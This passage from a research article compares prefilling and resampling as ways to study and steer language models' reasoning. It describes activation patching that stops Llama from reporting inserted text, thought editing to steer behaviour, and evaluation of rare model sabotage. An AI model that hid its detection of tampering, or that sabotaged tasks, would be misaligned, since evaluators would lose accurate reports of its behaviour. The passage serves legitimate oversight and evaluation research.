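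Inserted text can be foreign to a model because of its topic as well as its style. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the chat version of Llama usually settles on one food before writing its first word. Starting its answer with "Haggis is" led to higher entropy in the rest of the answer than using the same opening after a question about haggis. Prefilling an answer may therefore make the model less certain in general, apart from any effect of what the prefilled text says.

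Llama could also report prefilling when asked, apparently by comparing the answer with a plan stored at the positions of the user's question. The researchers tested this with a form of activation patching, replacing the stored values for "think of a food" with values from a question about haggis so that the stored plan matched the prefilled answer. In four of five topics, the probability that the model reported prefilling fell below 1%, and in the fifth it fell to 16%. The patch worked even after the model had finished its answer, and through different internal directions from those that track how surprising the text is. A model could therefore respond to inserted text as unfamiliar and still report that it wrote it. These experiments used older models and simple questions, so they don't show how large the effect is in long agentic tasks.

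### What resampling leaves out

Resampling avoids unfamiliar text by testing only alternatives that the model would produce. This limits what it can show, just as using only real data limits the comparison of models A and B, which agree whenever $x_1=x_2$. Two language models could respond identically to everything they write themselves but differently to text from an attacker or a human supervisor. Testing whether a supervisor can correct a robot by editing its reasoning requires editing the reasoning, as Trinh and colleagues did.

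Resampling can also be a weak way to change behavior. *Thought Editing* compared methods of steering models through their reasoning and found that inserting sentences at random positions worked best in most settings. Resampling didn't improve with more interventions. These findings conflict directly with Macar and colleagues' results. Resampling may be weak here because a model seldom writes thoughts that would steer it away from its usual behavior, so there are few to select.

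Macar and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the amount of computation it requires. Measuring every sentence in 20 pieces of reasoning, with 50 sentences each and 100 continuations per sentence, would take 100,000 continuations per model. Even then, a decision rate near 50% would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, so small effects could not be distinguished from sampling error.

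They reduced this problem in a study of how Qwen3-8B screens résumés. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning, resampled only once from each sentence, and pooled sentences with similar meanings. In seven of the eight résumés, a sentence reminding the model that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a "yes" by 1.9 to 7.5 percentage points. Pooling works only for sentences that come up often. If a model would begin a particular act of sabotage once in 100,000 runs, an evaluator would need about 100,000 runs to get one example in the model's own words. Prefilling provides an example immediately, so Wang and colleagues don't advise evaluators to give it up. They recommend separately reporting how often the model detects the inserted text and how often it resists it.
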